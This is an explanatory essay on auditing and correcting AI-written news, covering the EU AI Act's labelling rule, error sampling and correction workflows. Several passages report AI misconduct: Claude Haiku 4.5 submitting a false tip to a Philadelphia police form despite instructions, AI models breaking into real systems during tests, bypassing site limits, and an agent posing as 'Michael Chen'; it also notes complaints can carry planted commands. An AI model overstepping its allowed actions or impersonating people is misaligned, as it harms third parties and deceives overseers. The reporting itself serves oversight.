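The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a person to read AI-written news. Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

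The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, when the Act's transparency duties took effect, as LeggeZero's *Quanto sei trasparente?* explains. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included extra time for developers of existing AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, but no delay for publishers under Article 50(4).

Salmeri takes responsibility for Redazione Zero but doesn't review its articles, so the site probably has to label them, as it already does. The Act doesn't define "editorial control", so the site's charter and verifiers could arguably count, but that reading would let a fully automated site drop its labels, which seems to defeat the purpose of the exception. The exception should apply at Journal Métro, where the editor verifies every draft. It's less clear whether it covers a story that someone reads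 only after publication, as sometimes happens at RuntimeWire. The Act can apply to publishers outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI system's output.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €50,000 would face at most €1,500, about the cost of one day of human checking in the invented pipeline.

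Article 50 also requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. An agent that introduced itself as "Michael Chen" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But Article 50 doesn't cover accuracy, so a site can publish a false story and still comply fully if it clearly labels the story as AI-generated.

In early 2026, New York State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic announced a bill called the NY FAIR News Act. As announced, it would require the news organisations it covers to label content created substantially by generative AI, and to have an employee with editorial control review that content before publication.

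Such a law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because it interfered with editors' decisions. Supporters could answer that, apart from requiring a label, the New York bill regulates how an outlet works rather than what it publishes.

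What counts as a review would also matter. For the invented pipeline, spending five minutes on each article would take about four hours a day, while comparing every claim with its evidence would take 50 hours. If a law required review but accepted either method, it would push most publishers towards the five-minute read, which is the kind of review that misses plausible errors.

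## Finding and correcting errors after publication

A publisher whose agents publish without review can still have a person check some articles afterwards. This doesn't delay the news, and it shows how many errors reach readers.

### Auditing a random sample

In an *audit*, a person draws a random sample of published claims and checks each against the best available evidence. If the person checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 would have no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so 1 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. When an audit of *n* claims finds no errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

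| Claims checked, none wrong | Error rate probably below | Time at three minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |

At a fact-checker's usual pay, checking 300 claims would cost roughly $420 to $510. If the invented pipeline published all 50 of its articles each day, an auditor could check one claim from each and finish in six days, working two and a half hours a day. Errors tend to cluster in the same articles, so checking 300 claims from only 15 articles would reveal much less than checking one claim from each of 300.

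An audit of 300 claims can reveal that a pipeline has gone badly wrong, but it can't measure small improvements. With a checker that misses 20 percent of errors, about 0.7 percent of the invented pipeline's published claims are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about two errors on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. If the auditor found three errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

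Rare but dangerous claims need a separate audit. If 10 of the day's 1,000 claims are accusations against named people, a random sample of 300 will include only about three of them. Checking all 10 would take half an hour a day.

The auditor should be a person, even if no person approves stories before publication. An audit covers only a sample of stories, so it costs less than having people approve every one. An AI auditor would probably miss many of the same errors as the pipeline's AI checkers, so the audit would undercount them. A person can also phone the city clerk to check a fact. The auditor shouldn't see the checkers' verdicts, and should look for evidence beyond the pages the article cites, because those pages may contain the error.

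### Planting errors

An operator can measure a checker by planting errors in copies of old drafts and counting how many the checker catches, as Singh and Pawar did with wrong numbers. If it catches 80 of 100, its miss rate is about 20 percent, with a plausible range of 13 to 29 percent. The operator can then estimate how many real errors there are. If the same checker catches 24 in a day, the total is probably about 24 / 0.8 = 30, so about 6 got through.

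The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose the operator plants wrong numbers and the checker catches 80 percent of them, but the pipeline's real errors are mostly misread sources, of which the checker catches only 60 percent. The 24 errors it caught would then be 60 percent of 40, so it missed 16. Errors found through past audits and complaints are good models for planted ones, although they leave out any kind of error that nobody has noticed yet. The operator should also report the miss rate for each kind of error, because a checker can have a low average miss rate and still never catch a wrong attribution.

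A test that uses planted errors should run on a separate copy of the pipeline that has no access to the website and doesn't share notes with the live system. Otherwise, a planted claim could later turn up in a real article.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, works for errors. Suppose checker A finds 24 wrong claims, checker B finds 20, and 16 claims are on both lists. B found two-thirds of the errors on A's list. If B also finds two-thirds of all errors, its 20 must be two-thirds of the total:

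24 × 20 / 16 = 30

One checker found 24 errors and the other found 20, including 16 that both found, so together they found 28 different errors. The estimated total is 30 (24 × 20 ÷ 16), which leaves about 2 undiscovered. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance, but a person has to remove the false alarms from both lists.

The formula assumes that the errors A missed are no harder for B to find than the ones A caught. This is often untrue of two AI checkers. If both miss the same difficult errors, A's list consists mainly of easy ones, so B finds a larger share of that list than of all the errors, and the estimate is too low.

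The invented checkers from earlier show how misleading this estimate can be. Each catches 24 of 30 errors, and B misses 60 percent of the errors A misses. On average, both catch the same 21.6 errors, which gives an estimated total of 24 × 24 / 21.6, or about 26.7. Together they find 26.4, so the operator would think almost no errors were left when 3.6 remained. An error that neither checker could ever detect, such as a false figure in the only available source, has no effect on the estimate.

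The estimate can also be too high. A number-matching program and an AI judge are good at finding different errors, so their lists may overlap little even if few errors remain. An automated checker is probably best paired with a human auditor who uses different evidence, though a person will also miss the hardest errors.

### What correction counts show

RuntimeWire had issued three corrections in nearly 2,000 stories by August 2026, according to WIRED. Abu-Fadel reports that Redazione Zero has published four corrections, including one for the misread fact-check.

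RuntimeWire's three corrections could mean that it makes few errors or that it leaves most of them uncorrected. If it corrected every error, it is far more accurate than the newspapers in Maier's surveys, which corrected less than 2 percent of their flawed stories. If instead 11 percent of its stories contained an error, as in the invented pipeline when it cuts flagged claims, about 220 stories would be flawed and the site would have corrected just over 1 percent of them. There is no evidence that RuntimeWire makes that many mistakes, but the number of corrections doesn't rule it out.

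An error is also less likely to be found if few people read the story. Nicholas Diakopoulos told WIRED it wasn't yet clear that AI-written news sites had much of an audience. A report on a biotech start-up's funding round may reach only a few people who know the right figure, and most of them won't report the error.

The number of known incidents can rise just because someone searched more thoroughly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across that set in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth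 incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding known incidents again tests a search much as planting errors does, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on incidents that look different.

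Publishers could make their correction counts more informative by also reporting how many claims they audited and who found each error. Ten corrections from an audit of 3,000 claims would be a better sign than three corrections and no audit.

After correcting an error, the operator should also look for its cause. In a 2024 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the communication scholar Mike Ananny argues that a free press must be able to find and correct its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this ability because so much about it is unknown. An operator who rents a model usually can't learn why it misread a fact-check, but can look up which documents the model received and whether a checker flagged the incorrect sentence. The operator can then recheck every other article that relied on a fact-check.

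### Who decides on a complaint

Readers of Redazione Zero can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, according to Abu-Fadel. The site's publisher, Emilio Salmeri, makes the final decision on whether to correct or withdraw a story, because he doesn't want the system to judge itself. It is sensible to have a person decide at this stage, because the site's AI verifiers have already approved the article and might well approve it again. But Salmeri is judging complaints against his own site. An outside referee would be more independent, though a small publisher may not be able to afford one.

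Even a 48-hour deadline for corrections can be too long, because most news stories lose readers quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an article's remaining readers arrive each day. Half of all its readers would have seen it after one day, and three-quarters after two. A correction made at the deadline would miss those three-quarters unless they returned to the page.

The pipeline could use a rule that takes down a disputed article immediately only if a program can confirm a basic fault, such as a quotation that isn't on the cited page or an accusation against someone whom the source never names. Other complaints would wait for the publisher, who would review those about accusations first. If the pipeline instead took down every disputed article until the publisher had looked at it, anyone could temporarily suppress a true story by complaining.

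A complaint form should ask which sentence is wrong and why. It shouldn't require proof, because a falsely accused person may have no document that disproves the accusation. An agent can collect evidence for the publisher, but it shouldn't be able to edit or delete articles, because a complaint, like a web page, can contain planted commands. An operator can test the whole procedure by submitting a complaint about a real error found in an audit and timing the response.

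### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A complaint procedure can't help if nobody knows there is a problem. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in and submitted the form for a real case.

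ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model's message as "I may have information regarding this case." Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) calls the tip a made-up eyewitness account, but the quoted words don't mention witnessing anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
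| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Most of the delay in correcting the false tip came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, which is also a long time to leave a false statement in a homicide file, although this one never reached the file. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police told the Associated Press they had been unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept the tip from misleading an investigator, but it also meant that no investigator could ask where the tip came from.

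Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of incident as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and doesn't name the organisations involved. It says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems accurate for the Philadelphia tip, but the outcome depended on a filter that Anthropic didn't control.

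The evidence was in Anthropic's logs for all 72 days. If a program had listed every form the model submitted to an outside website, someone would probably have noticed the tip the next morning. A news pipeline can keep a similar list of every article, email and form its agents send out, and a person can read a sample each day. The list should not be limited to messages that a checker considers suspicious, because the checker may not recognise the problem.

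According to Novaknown's headline, Claude had been told not to submit anything destructive, so the instruction did not prevent the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A publisher that finds a serious error can similarly suspend that category of story until it understands the cause, though this leaves the subject uncovered in the meantime.

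### Correcting every copy

Correcting an article on the website often leaves the same error elsewhere. WIRED reports that RuntimeWire translates its stories and turns some into a daily podcast and videos with artificial voices. Suppose a pipeline wrongly reports the Tucson vote as 5–2. By Wednesday, the error could be in the original story, a Spanish translation, a podcast and a second story about "a divided council". A search for "5–2" would miss the podcast and the second story.

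A pipeline can deal with this in six steps:

1. **Record where each claim goes.** When an agent uses a claim, a program adds the new text to that claim's record. This includes translations, audio and any conclusion drawn from the claim, such as "divided".
2. **Correct the shared notes first.** Otherwise, the next article may repeat the error. The notes should keep the false claim, marked as rejected, so that a checker can recognise it if it comes back from another website.
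3. **Correct the article and add a note.** The note should begin with the right fact: "The council voted 6–1. An earlier version of this article gave the vote as 5–2." A program that keeps only the first sentence will then keep the true one.
4. **Add a notice that software can read.** Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages, has a "correction" property for this. The page's modification date should change too. If the publisher withdraws the article, the server can return status code 410, which means that the page is permanently gone.
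5. **Update the feeds.** Deleting a story from a news feed doesn't delete the copies that other sites have already collected. The pipeline should send the corrected version under the story's original identifier, so that the receiving software can replace the old text. For a withdrawn story, it should send an explicit notice.
6. **Remake the translations and audio.** The pipeline should produce them again from the corrected article and check them. Listeners who have downloaded the podcast will still have the old file, so the next episode needs a spoken correction.

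These steps work best inside the publisher's own system. A licensing contract can require a partner such as MSN to apply corrections within an hour, but a site that rewrites stories without permission has no such obligation, and the publisher may not know the site exists.

People who get news through AI assistants may also miss corrections. In *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?*, Daudens (2026) quotes Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC, who expects that audiences may not know a piece of journalism came from the BBC or what the original story was. Someone who doesn't know where a claim came from can't check whether the publisher has corrected it. Daudens is working on ways to keep the evidence behind a story visible when another company's agent delivers the answer.

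### Whether AI assistants notice a retraction

The clearest measurements of whether AI models take corrections into account come from science, where journals formally retract papers. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. The model assessed the quality of each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. It answered yes, or leaned that way, about two-thirds of the time.

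GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and an assistant that searches the web is more likely to find a retraction. But when MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, none of them mentioned the retractions.

| Tool, June 2025 | Retracted papers cited, of 21 |
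|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Elicit | 5 |

Consensus then began using better retraction data, and in a repeat test in August it cited five of the papers, down from 18. The test covered only one product and a small set of papers, but it suggests that machine-readable notices help when the receiving system uses them.

AI assistants may pick up news corrections more or less reliably than scientific retractions. A news site usually corrects the page itself, so an assistant that opens the current page will find the corrected version, while a retracted paper often stays online with its text unchanged. But retractions are listed in dedicated databases, and news has no similar shared list of corrections. ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia showed that an assistant can repeat a claim even after a major newspaper has debunked it. Nobody seems to have measured how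 often assistants repeat a news error after the original publisher corrects it.

A publisher can check whether its own corrections reach AI assistants. After a serious correction, a program could ask several assistants how the Tucson council voted, without mentioning either count, and repeat the question a week and a month later. If an assistant still gives the incorrect 5–2 count, its citations may lead to an uncorrected copy, which the publisher can ask the site hosting it to fix. If the assistant cites nothing, the error may come from its training data, and the publisher can only report the problem to the company that runs the assistant.
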